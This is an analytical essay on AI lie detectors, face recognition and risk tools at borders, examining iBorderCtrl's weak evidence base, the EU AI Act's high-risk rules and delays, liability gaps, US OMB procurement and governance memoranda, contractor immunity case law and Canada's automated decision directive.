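The Intercept's reporter took the test before crossing the border between Serbia and Hungary. She answered every question honestly, but the software marked 4 of her 16 answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian policeman told her the result called for further checks, though nobody carried them out. Travellers did not usually see their results, and she obtained hers only through a request under data protection law.

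Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University built the lie detector. O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, explain that the software cuts the video of each answer into one-second slots and describes each slot with 38 numbers, which record details such as whether the left eye is half closed. A neural network gives every slot a score *d* between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The score for an answer with *n* usable slots is the average:

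*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

An answer counts as truthful if *D* is −0.05 or lower and as deceptive if it is 0.05 or higher. Anything in between is "unknown".

### A test on 32 people

To train and test the network, the researchers recruited 32 people and had each pack a suitcase. Fifteen packed harmless things and answered truthfully. The other 17 received a false identity and an invented relative, and an accomplice of the researchers slipped a prohibited item into their luggage, such as soap powder representing drugs. All 32 then answered 13 questions from a still picture of the avatar, which a researcher operated by hand.

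The researchers trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the remaining liar and truth-teller. They did this nine times, choosing the test pair at random each time. On average, the network correctly classified 73.66% of the liars' material and 75.55% of the truth-tellers' material, but it scored 100% on five of the nine liars and 10% on another. Because the test included so few people and their scores varied so much, the true average for liars could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 100%. The test therefore does not rule out that the software detects liars no better than a coin toss.

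Accuracy rose to almost 97% when material from the same people appeared in both the training and the test data. A border force can learn very little from this figure, because the software will not have seen most travellers before. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged the problem and expected that a larger group of participants would improve the results.

*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) sets out the main scientific objections. Reviews of earlier experiments found that judging lies from non-verbal behaviour is about as accurate as chance, perhaps because honest people also make an effort to seem honest when much depends on it. The researchers had more than 86,000 slots, but these came from only 30 people, and slots from the same person resemble each other. Training a network on 38 features with so few people creates a serious risk that it merely memorises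 them. Participants told to lie by a scientist may also behave differently from smugglers.

According to their paper, one of the 38 numbers was the person's sex. Seven of the ten women in the experiment were in the lying group, compared with 10 of the 22 men. A program that ignored faces and classified every woman as lying and every man as honest would have been right about 19 of the 32 participants, or 59%.

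Part of the criticism does not apply to the software. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik attack the theory that fleeting facial expressions betray lies, but the developers say that their software does not rely on this theory and learns from any combination of small movements. The method still depends on the assumption that different people lie in similar ways, and there is little support for that assumption when the software recognises one liar every time and another 10% of the time.

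Even with the reported accuracy, the software would flag more honest travellers than liars at a real border if few travellers lied. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculate that if 5% of 1,000 travellers lied, it would flag about 37 of the 50 liars and 232 honest travellers, so fewer than 14% of those flagged would be lying. The reporter's result also looks unsurprising at this accuracy. If the software wrongly flags 24.45% of true answers, an honest person should expect about 4 false results out of 16. Only about 1 honest traveller in 90 would get none, assuming that errors on different answers are independent.

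### The project's defence

The project conceded on its website that the lie detector would affect fundamental rights, but argued that discrimination could not occur because the test was voluntary. This is a poor argument because consent makes an experiment easier to justify but does not stop software from misjudging some groups more often than others.

The European Commission defended the project as only research. In a written answer, *Parliamentary question* (2020), it said that the project had not envisaged "the piloting or deployment of an actually working system" and had reported testing only its own staff. The project's final report, *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, published on CORDIS, the EU's website for research results, instead describes "extensive piloting tests" in three countries, in which Hungarian, Latvian and Greek border officers took part. The Intercept's reporter,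 who also tried the system, was not on the project's staff either. The Commission was more convincing when it said that nobody should put such research into operation without carefully assessing the results and their effect on society.

That assessment would have had little evidence to draw on. The final report calls the results of individual modules "promising". But according to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted that the project had not evaluated how many people the system classified as possible liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it made more errors for some groups.

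### What the EU courts let the public see

Breyer, a German civil liberties campaigner who sat in the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, asked the European Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, for the project's documents. The agency released some of them in part, and in March 2019 he sued for the rest.

The General Court ruled partly in his favour in December 2021. De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, explains that the agency had not fully examined his request for papers on the project's authorisation and had disclosed too little about how the project was carried out. The agency had to release passages on the reliability, ethics and legality of automated lie detection in general, but it could withhold those about iBorderCtrl itself to protect the participants' commercial interests. The withheld material includes the project's own ethical and legal assessments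 and covers the risk of false positives and the measures against discrimination.

Breyer appealed, no longer disputing that the documents were commercially sensitive but arguing that the public interest in them outweighed this. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023, holding that public funding alone did not decide the matter. It did correct the General Court on one point, which may help later applicants. It held that the participants' legal duty to respect fundamental rights did not show that they had done so, and could not justify refusing documents that would let the public check. In *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, Breyer concludes from the ruling that only the tools and technologies a project develops can count as trade secrets, and that its results are not automatically secret.

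The outcome is still unsatisfactory for anyone whom such software might accuse. The courts treated discussion of false positives as commercial information, but an error rate is the most useful fact a traveller could have for contesting a score. One project document that was released, a communications plan, acknowledges that using lie detection at borders would require "a statutory legal basis" and proposes promoting the necessary reforms to members of the European Parliament, the Commission and border authorities.

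### Where the AI Act puts border systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and requires testing, oversight, records and transparency for a longer list of *high-risk systems*. *Uses of AI in migration and border control* (2022), by the digital rights group Access Now, had proposed banning AI polygraphs in migration management, along with software that profiles individual migrants. Legislators put both on the high-risk list instead.

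Annex III of the Act lists four high-risk uses in migration, asylum and border control. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's guidance page *Migration, asylum and border control management*.

| Listed use | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Polygraphs and similar tools | Software that gives an officer a credibility indicator during an interview | Software that only transcribes or translates the interview |
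| Assessing the risk a person poses | A score that helps a guard decide whom to send to secondary inspection | Forecasts of migration that involve no identifiable person |
| Examining asylum, visa and residence applications | Software that judges whether an applicant's story is plausible | Software that answers applicants' routine questions |
| Detecting, recognising or identifying people | Live face recognition at a crossing; a tower whose alert sends out a patrol | Checks of travel documents; estimates of crowd size |

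iBorderCtrl would clearly be high-risk as a polygraph. A vehicle scanner would be high-risk if its software looked for hidden people, but presumably not if it looked only for drugs. The Commission draws one line in a place that invites evasion. Software that flags vehicles for unusually long journeys is not covered if it sends them to a technical inspection, even if guards then routinely check the passengers too. A border force could describe a tool as concerned only with vehicles and question the people inside every one it flagged.

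High-risk status does not make a lie detector lawful. *Recital 60 High-risk AI systems in migration and asylum* (ai-act-law.eu) classifies such systems as high-risk "insofar as their use is permitted" under other EU and national law. A border force would therefore still need the statutory basis that the iBorderCtrl partners knew they lacked.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A border force may therefore use such software on travellers, if other law allows, although it normally may not use it on its own officers. This difference is hard to defend on the Act's own reasoning. The recitals base the ban on serious doubts about the science and on the imbalance of power at work and in education, and both reasons apply at least as strongly to a traveller facing a border guard who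 can refuse entry or order a search.

### What provider and deployer would owe

A British company that wanted to sell an improved version of the Manchester lie detector to an EU border force would have to comply with the AI Act. As Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act covers providers who place systems on the EU market even if they are based elsewhere. The company would have to identify and reduce risks, test the system, and document how it works. It would also have to design the software to record its operation automatically and to let a person supervise it. Data from thirty-two people in a laboratory would fall far short of Article 10's requirement that training data be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the deployer will use the system.

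A bigger experiment could fix that defect without improving the product. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and makes the provider state the figure in the instructions, but it sets no minimum. For polygraphs, the provider also does its own conformity assessment. A company that tested 5,000 people and honestly reported 75% accuracy would have a fair argument that it had complied, although most of the people its software flagged as liars would be innocent. The legislators should at least have required independent evidence that what a system measures is connected with lying.

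(The company might face an outside assessment if its software also counted as emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Whether a lie is an intention in this sense is open to argument.)

The border force, as deployer, would have several duties of its own:

- It must follow the instructions and monitor how the system performs.
- It must put trained people with enough authority in charge of oversight.
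- It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Before first use, it must assess the effect on fundamental rights, including who could suffer harm and how it will handle complaints, and notify the supervisory authority of the result.
- It must tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them, subject to exceptions for law enforcement.

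Human oversight of a lie detector would be difficult. An officer can check a face match against a passport photograph, but has nothing to check a score of 48 against. The network combines 38 numbers in ways that, according to Breyer, even the developers cannot explain. Anyone who took oversight seriously would have to ignore the score and look for other evidence, so the score would only raise suspicion.

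The Act gives the traveller two direct rights. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, which for border systems will usually be the national data protection authority. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This second right applies only if the decision has legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person. A refusal of entry would qualify, but twenty minutes of extra questions might not. The border force could also give a brief answer, for example that a low score had led an officer to ask about the traveller's hotel booking, without explaining why the score was low.

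Neither right entitles a traveller to compensation, and each member state decides how far its own authorities can be fined. The border force may delete the logs after six months, so a traveller should ask for them promptly.

### Exceptions for border authorities

High-risk systems normally go into a public EU database, where a journalist or lawyer could find out which body uses which system. Systems for migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Border forces also enter less information and may omit the summary of their rights assessment. Even where a system's settings need to stay secret, hiding its existence is hard to justify, because travellers who do not know that software was involved have no reason to ask for an explanation. The Act does allow bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality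 bodies, to obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, so they may be able to learn of systems that travellers do not know about.

Border authorities can also be exempted from the Act's two-person check. If a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for border control if they consider it disproportionate.

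Such an exception could leave more false alerts, as the figures from the invented port show. If each reviewer performed like the volunteers whom Edakoth and colleagues tested, one check would leave about 2 false alerts and 1.2 true ones. A second, independent check would reduce these to 0.4 and 0.8, raising the share of correct alerts from just over a third to about two-thirds. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the same lookalikes will often fool both reviewers, and the second check also loses some genuine matches. A second check would still be worth the extra minute before an officer detains someone. Lawmakers who want to drop the requirement should have to show that a port cannot spare the staff.

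A third exception covers border control areas. Article 5 bans live face recognition for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, except for a few purposes such as finding abducted people. Under the recitals, these spaces do not include border control, and an airport can contain both public and non-public areas. Police who scanned shoppers in a departure lounge could therefore break the ban, while the same cameras in the passport hall would be classed only as high-risk.

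### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5, including the one on inferring emotions at work and in education |
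| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for border systems and the other uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems that were already on the market or in service before the duties began |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI components of the large EU databases that were on the market or in service before 2 August 2027 |

The last row covers AI in the Entry/Exit System, ETIAS, and the EU's visa, asylum and police databases. The amendments did not change this rule, and the longer periods do not suspend the bans.

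A system counts as already on the market if one unit of the same type and model was on the market before the deadline. A border force could install one lie detector in November 2027 and a hundred more of the same model in 2028, and none would have to comply until August 2030 unless the design changed significantly. This gives suppliers a reason to release a product just before the duties begin and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make it fairer.

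The official reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late, that many member states had not set up the authorities to enforce the Act, and that meeting the duties without either would cost too much. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The Act required them by February 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) appeared in May. A company can reasonably complain if it does not know which tests will count.

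A border force has a much weaker case for delay than a provider, because it needs no technical standard to keep logs, train its officers or record whom a system might harm. The legislators could have postponed the provider's duties but not the deployer's, at least for public authorities. Instead, they postponed both, so travellers have to wait for these protections even though border forces already use some of the systems.

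The rights to complain and to receive an explanation are in a part of the Act that has applied since August 2026 and that the postponement does not mention. A traveller can already complain about a banned practice. An explanation will be harder to get before December 2027, because that right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed.

### Why the new product liability rules do not cover detention

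The AI Act sets duties for suppliers but leaves compensation to other laws. One is the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer.

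The directive also addresses the problem that led to Breyer's defeat. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

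But the claimant must first have suffered a kind of damage that Article 6 lists:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to mental health;
- damage to property, except the product itself and anything used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

The directive does not list loss of liberty as a form of compensable damage. Suppose a lie detector wrongly labels a woman high-risk and officers hold her for eight hours, so that she misses a €400 flight. She is not injured, and her property and data are undamaged. The flight is a purely financial loss, and under the recitals such losses, like discrimination and breaches of privacy, cannot by themselves trigger liability. She therefore has no claim under the directive, however defective the software was, and cannot use its rules on evidence.

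If the detention left her with a diagnosed anxiety disorder, the supplier might have to pay for her treatment and, where national law allows it, for the distress that followed from the illness. She would still have to show that the defect caused the disorder. Mistakes by officers would not reduce the supplier's liability, since the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party contributed to the damage. It is strange that she can claim nothing for eight hours in a cell unless they make her ill, but legislators designed these rules for exploding appliances and faulty medicines, and extended them to software without adding the harms that border software typically causes.

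Another proposed law, the Commission's draft AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have helped. It would have applied to fault-based claims for any harm that national law recognises, which could include wrongful detention. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a breach of duty had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The woman can still sue the state for the detention, or claim under data protection law if someone processed her data unlawfully. To win damages from the supplier for her lost hours, she would have to prove fault and causation under ordinary national law, which may not entitle her to see the test results.

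## Government purchasing rules and the liability of contractors

A border agency has a contract with the company that built its lie detector, but a traveller wrongly flagged as lying does not. Before signing, the agency can require tests, records and access that no traveller could obtain later. If it doesn't, the evidence a traveller needs may never be created.

### What a buyer can demand

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on federal agencies' use of AI. The one on purchasing, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them. It exempts national security systems.

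| Term | What a border agency could ask for | What M-25-22 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Tests on the agency's own photographs, which the supplier has never seen | Required for independent evaluations |
| Error limits | A maximum false alert rate, overall and by age, sex and origin | Agencies "are encouraged" to set performance standards |
| Audit access | A right to examine the system at any time | Suppliers must give agencies the access and time to evaluate it |
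| Logs | The images, score, threshold and software version behind each alert | No specific requirement |
| Incident reports | Prompt notice of known errors and data leaks | No specific requirement, though agencies should consider asking for notice of new AI features |
| Personal data | No copying, and deletion on a fixed date | Privacy terms required; suppliers may keep data only when reasonably necessary, and may not train commercial AI on non-public data without consent |
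| Indemnity | A promise to repay the agency for damages that a defect causes | Not among the listed terms |

The rule that keeps test data from suppliers is probably the most useful, because a supplier that had seen the photographs could tune its software to them. OMB also wants the test data to resemble what the system will process in use, which for an app that agents use on the street means phone pictures taken in bad light. The rule on disclosing results is narrow. It prevents contracts from barring an agency from sharing results internally, but a supplier can still insist that travellers never see them.

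A contract that limits a face recognition system's rate of false alerts should also fix the match threshold and the size of the watchlist, because the rate depends on both. Suppose a contract allows false alerts for at most 0.1% of travellers, and the supplier meets that limit with a watchlist of 1,000 faces. If the agency later doubles the list at the same threshold, the rate will rise to about 0.2%, and the agency and the supplier can each blame the other.

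An indemnity mostly moves money between the supplier and the government. The supplier pays when the agency has to compensate someone, and the discretionary-function exception often protects the agency from having to. Travellers benefit only indirectly, because a supplier that expects to pay for errors has a reason to prevent them.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. OMB planned a shared online collection that could include standard contract clauses, but only the executive branch would have access. A traveller's lawyer therefore cannot use it to check whether CBP left out a term that other agencies routinely require.

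### When AI counts as high-impact

The other memorandum, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to *high-impact AI*, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can count as high-impact even if an officer reviews every result.

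OMB presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact, including biometric identification by law enforcement, tracking people or vehicles, assessing the risk posed by foreigners who want to enter the country, and robot movements that could seriously injure someone. Most of the American systems described so far would fall into one of these categories.

The definition in M-25-21 uses the phrase "a principal basis", but a footnote in M-25-22 gives it as "the primary basis". A face match that was half of an officer's reason for holding someone could be a principal basis but hardly the primary one. The wording in M-25-21 should prevail, since the footnote is presented only as a restatement of it, but an agency that wanted to avoid the rules could cite the footnote.

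Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must test the system in a way that reflects real-world results and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. That signature could matter a good deal for accountability because it identifies one person who decided that the system was good enough.

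While the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and let users and the public give feedback. People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate". To meet this duty, an agency may extend an existing appeals process, so Homeland Security could perhaps rely on DHS TRIP, whose closing letters normally give very little explanation.

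Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for each high-impact use, and had to stop any use that did not comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Pilot programs are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable.

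OMB does not require an agency that shuts down a failed tool to review the decisions it made using the tool. People who lost something because of the tool would have to find out for themselves that it was the cause.

### How Homeland Security classifies its tools

Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The inventory that Homeland Security posted in January 2026 listed more than 200, nearly 37% more than in July 2025 (FedScoop, 2026). Law enforcement was the most common purpose, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

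GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found gaps in DHS's AI inventory and recommended that the department fill them. In February GAO found that the inventory contained the required information, EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports. That was progress, but GAO did not check whether the systems worked.

The department has since changed several entries. The table combines details from EconoTimes and from FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

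| Tool | Classification by mid-2026 | What the entry omits |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify (ICE) | High-impact, in use | Any error rate or monitoring results |
| Elite, which suggests addresses to agents (ICE) | Presumed high-impact, but the department decided it is not | Evidence of how accurate the addresses are |
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | Downgraded from high-impact | The reason, and the safeguards listed earlier |
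| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | High-impact, moved back to a pilot | The reason, and all details of safeguards |
| Answer Engine, a screening tool (TSA, the airport security agency) | Raised to high-impact | An appeal process, which the department calls not applicable |

ICE's entry for Mobile Fortify also shows that ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates. This may be acceptable if CBP tests them under the conditions in which ICE uses them. A test on airport photographs would not be enough for an app that agents use in car parks. On monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, the entry reads "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established".

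The decision on Elite is debatable. The department argues that the software only extracts addresses from records and that officers check the addresses before acting. But a tool can still be high-impact even if officers check its output. If agents choose which street to visit because of the app, its output looks like a principal basis for that visit, even if they have other reasons for each arrest.

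The plate reader's return to pilot status is harder to defend. The department had said the tool became operational in September 2025, and the change exempts it from most of the mandatory safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, was more troubled by CBP's downgrade of its traveller identity tool, for which CBP had filled in the safeguards and then deleted them. An agency ought to explain a downgrade more fully than other entries, because the downgrade ends its duty to explain.

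FedScoop also reports that the update with most of the missing safeguards appeared in July, months after the deadline. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked what had happened to the tools during those months, since agencies were supposed to stop using any that did not comply.

Other critics worry about AI uses missing from the public inventory. According to Lawfare, records from a freedom of information lawsuit show that ICE ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public list had 23. EconoTimes reports that an inspector general's audit found 66 uses across the department that officials had left out of public reporting without formal justification. It also reports that OMB dropped an explicit 2024 requirement to check whether systems perform worse for some demographic groups. That is a serious loss for face recognition, because false match rates can differ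 greatly by country of birth.

### Whether a traveller can enforce the memoranda

A traveller cannot sue an agency merely for breaking M-25-21. OMB wrote in a footnote that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Enforcement falls mostly to OMB, though GAO, inspectors general and Congress can investigate.

The memorandum could still help someone with an ordinary damages claim. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that a federal agency had licensed it without first receiving test data that the law required. The Supreme Court held that the discretionary-function exception did not bar that claim, because the agency had no choice about requiring the data.

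The Canadian engineer whom officers held at Newark could likewise argue that CBP had no choice but to test its software before deployment, and to switch it off after 3 April 2026 if it did not comply. Her argument would be weaker than the family's because the vaccine rules were in statutes and regulations, whereas M-25-21 is internal government guidance, and much of it depends on what is "suitable" or "appropriate". She would also need to prove that the lack of testing caused her detention. But a duty to test before deployment is much more specific than a duty to oversee, so she should build her case on the duty to test.

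### The vendor that could copy passengers' documents

Good privacy terms in a contract may not protect people if nobody checks that the vendor follows them. At many American airports, a TSA camera compares a passenger's face with the picture on their identity document. In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general published a summary of an audit of this technology. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a vendor could access and extract images of passports and driving licences without the TSA's knowledge.

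*DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) reports that the audit found a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passengers' privacy, but that the detailed findings are classified. The public findings concern what the vendor could do and do not establish that anyone extracted the images. If the agency could not detect extraction, however, it may also struggle to assure passengers that none occurred.

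The agency needed technical controls as well as a ban on copying, because only the vendor would have known if the ban was broken. The agency could have held the encryption keys, given vendor staff access only for specific repairs, and received its own log of every file they opened. M-25-22 requires agencies to oversee suppliers throughout a contract, but it does not specify any of these controls.

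A passenger whose passport image leaked would be unlikely to receive compensation. The Privacy Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court limited the damages they can recover from the government under the Act to proven financial loss, which does not include worry about identity theft.

### When a supplier shares the government's protection

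Suppliers of border technology do not have sovereign immunity, but two older Supreme Court decisions can protect them from liability when they did what the government asked.

In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company built dikes on the Missouri River for the government, and the altered current washed away part of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable because Congress had validly authorised the work and the company had stayed within that authority.

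*Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) concerns the design of equipment. A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea, and its co-pilot drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
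3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Two rulings in 2026 limited contractors' use of these defences. GEO Group runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado for ICE, and detainees sued it over forced cleaning and pay of a dollar a day. A trial judge rejected GEO's *Yearsley* defence because ICE had neither directed nor required those practices, according to the Federalist Society. GEO wanted to appeal immediately, but on 25 February the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that it could not. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) reports that the Court refused because *Yearsley* offers "a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit".

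Litigation Conferences' *SCOTUS Rejects Contractor Immunity Sought by Prison Company* quotes Justice Elena Kagan explaining that *Yearsley* protection ends when a contractor acts under an illegal authorisation or exceeds a legal one. The Court did not decide whether GEO had broken the law, but a supplier that loses on *Yearsley* before trial must now normally continue with the case, including handing over documents. FBT Gibbons' *A Shield Not an Escape Hatch* (2026) points out that qualified immunity remains open as a defence, because the Court has never settled whether a corporate contractor can claim it.

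In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, decided on 22 April, a soldier sued a military contractor over a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for Fluor, which had allegedly failed to supervise him as its contract and the military's instructions required. The Court ruled six to three that *Boyle* does not protect a contractor that departs from the government's instructions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026). It sent the case back, so Fluor may still win. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that such lawsuits would interfere with the government's power to wage war. Six justices did not accept that argument even in a war zone, so a supplier is unlikely to do better at an airport.

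According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), *Hencely* lets plaintiffs proceed by showing that what the contractor did differed from what the government wanted. Robert Wagman, a lawyer at the firm, thinks the ruling "does not change anything", because contractors can still claim protection in other cases.

Neither ruling concerned software. Courts also disagree on whether *Boyle* covers suppliers of non-military equipment. The federal appeals court covering New Jersey has applied it to them, while the court covering California has limited it to military equipment. A company whose system raises a false alert at Newark may therefore have a defence that it would not have in Los Angeles.

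Where *Boyle* applies, it can leave a traveller with nobody to sue. If CBP orders a loose threshold and the supplier delivers exactly that, *Boyle* protects the supplier, and the discretionary-function exception probably protects CBP. The traveller's best chance against the supplier is to prove that it delivered something other than what CBP ordered, which requires good records.

### How a missing clause can defeat a claim

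Suppose that CBP's contract for the software at Newark contains this clause, with invented figures:

> The Supplier shall set the match threshold at 0.70 and shall not change it without the Agency's written approval. For every alert on which an officer acts, the Supplier shall record both images, the score, the threshold and the software version, keep the record for three years, and give it to the Agency within ten days of a request.

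If an update lowers the threshold to 0.60 and nobody tells CBP, the engineer's face, which scores 0.64 against the wanted woman's photograph, triggers an alert, and an officer locks the engineer in a room for six hours. *Boyle* does not protect the supplier, because it did not conform to the specification. The engineer can use the record to show that the change caused the alert, since the software would not have flagged her at the agreed setting.

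Without the second sentence, the supplier would overwrite its logs after 30 days, before she had found out which company made the software. She might still learn about the update from other documents, but not what her score was. It could have been 0.75, which would have set off an alert under either threshold, so she could not prove that the change made any difference. The supplier would have to prove its *Boyle* defence, but the case might end before that point.

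Three years also covers the usual deadlines for filing a claim against the government. The clause limits the harm to privacy by applying only to alerts that an officer acts on.

The engineer could not normally sue for breach of the clause, because she is not a party to the contract. Even with the record, she would need to persuade a New Jersey court that a software company owes damages for lost hours when she was not physically injured. Without the clause, she would probably lose before a judge reached that question.

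### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal Treasury Board policy, applies to software that makes or supports administrative decisions about people. Before using such software, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose weighted answers place the system on one of four levels, from level I (little or no impact) to level IV (very high and irreversible impact).

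Higher levels require more thorough outside review and fuller explanations, and at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Departments must publish the assessment, tell people about the automation, explain decisions and inform people of any recourse they have. Strong safeguards, which the department itself reports, can also lower the score, so a system slightly above the threshold for level III can drop to level II, where a person need not make every final decision.

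The duty to offer recourse does not create a new right of appeal. If Canada refuses a visitor visa to someone abroad, that person can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, normally within 60 days, but needs the court's permission to proceed. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a work permit applicant objected that officers had used Chinook, a tool that summarises files. The judge held that an officer had made the decision and that the court had to assess whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI.

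### What disclosure did for visa applicants

In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined whether these disclosures help the people they concern. They studied the software that Canada's immigration department uses to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. The software can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, but an officer still checks whether the person is admissible, and only officers can refuse an applicant.

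The researchers analysed the department's impact assessment and a review by the National Research Council, a government research body. They then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration in September 2025. Software grouped the posts by topic, and the researchers read the posts in the three groups specifically about visitor visas, about 5% of the total.

The system looks accountable in its documentation. The department chose a decision tree, a model whose steps people can follow, and kept it when reviewers suggested trying more complex ones. The department also reports bias tests, audit trails and records of officers' overrides, though many of these documents are not public. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, only nine of which require a long written answer. It places the system at level II but rates its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

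Applicants on Reddit had different concerns. One said Canada had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds, although he had 1,500 Canadian dollars for a layover of about four hours. Others compared waiting times to estimate when they might hear back, or asked whether having an American visa would speed things up. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused once asked whether applying again would hurt their chances. Das and colleagues conclude that applicants can't see the reasoning, face different obstacles depending on where they come from, and bear burdens from waiting that the assessment barely covers.

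Reddit users are not a representative sample, deleted posts are missing, and 5% of the collection is only about 160 posts. The study also does not compare this visa system with one that uses no software, where people would surely ask many of the same questions. The evidence therefore does not show that the algorithm caused the confusion, though it does suggest that publishing an assessment did little to relieve it.

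Officers do not see the sorting rules or the software's analysis, which should protect them from automation bias. This safeguard may also make the sorting harder to explain, because an officer who does not know why the software sent a file to the slow queue cannot tell the applicant.

Disclosure about software also cannot explain a decision that a person made. The man with the four-hour layover would have learned nothing useful from the decision tree, because an officer had refused him. He needed a letter stating how much money would have been enough.
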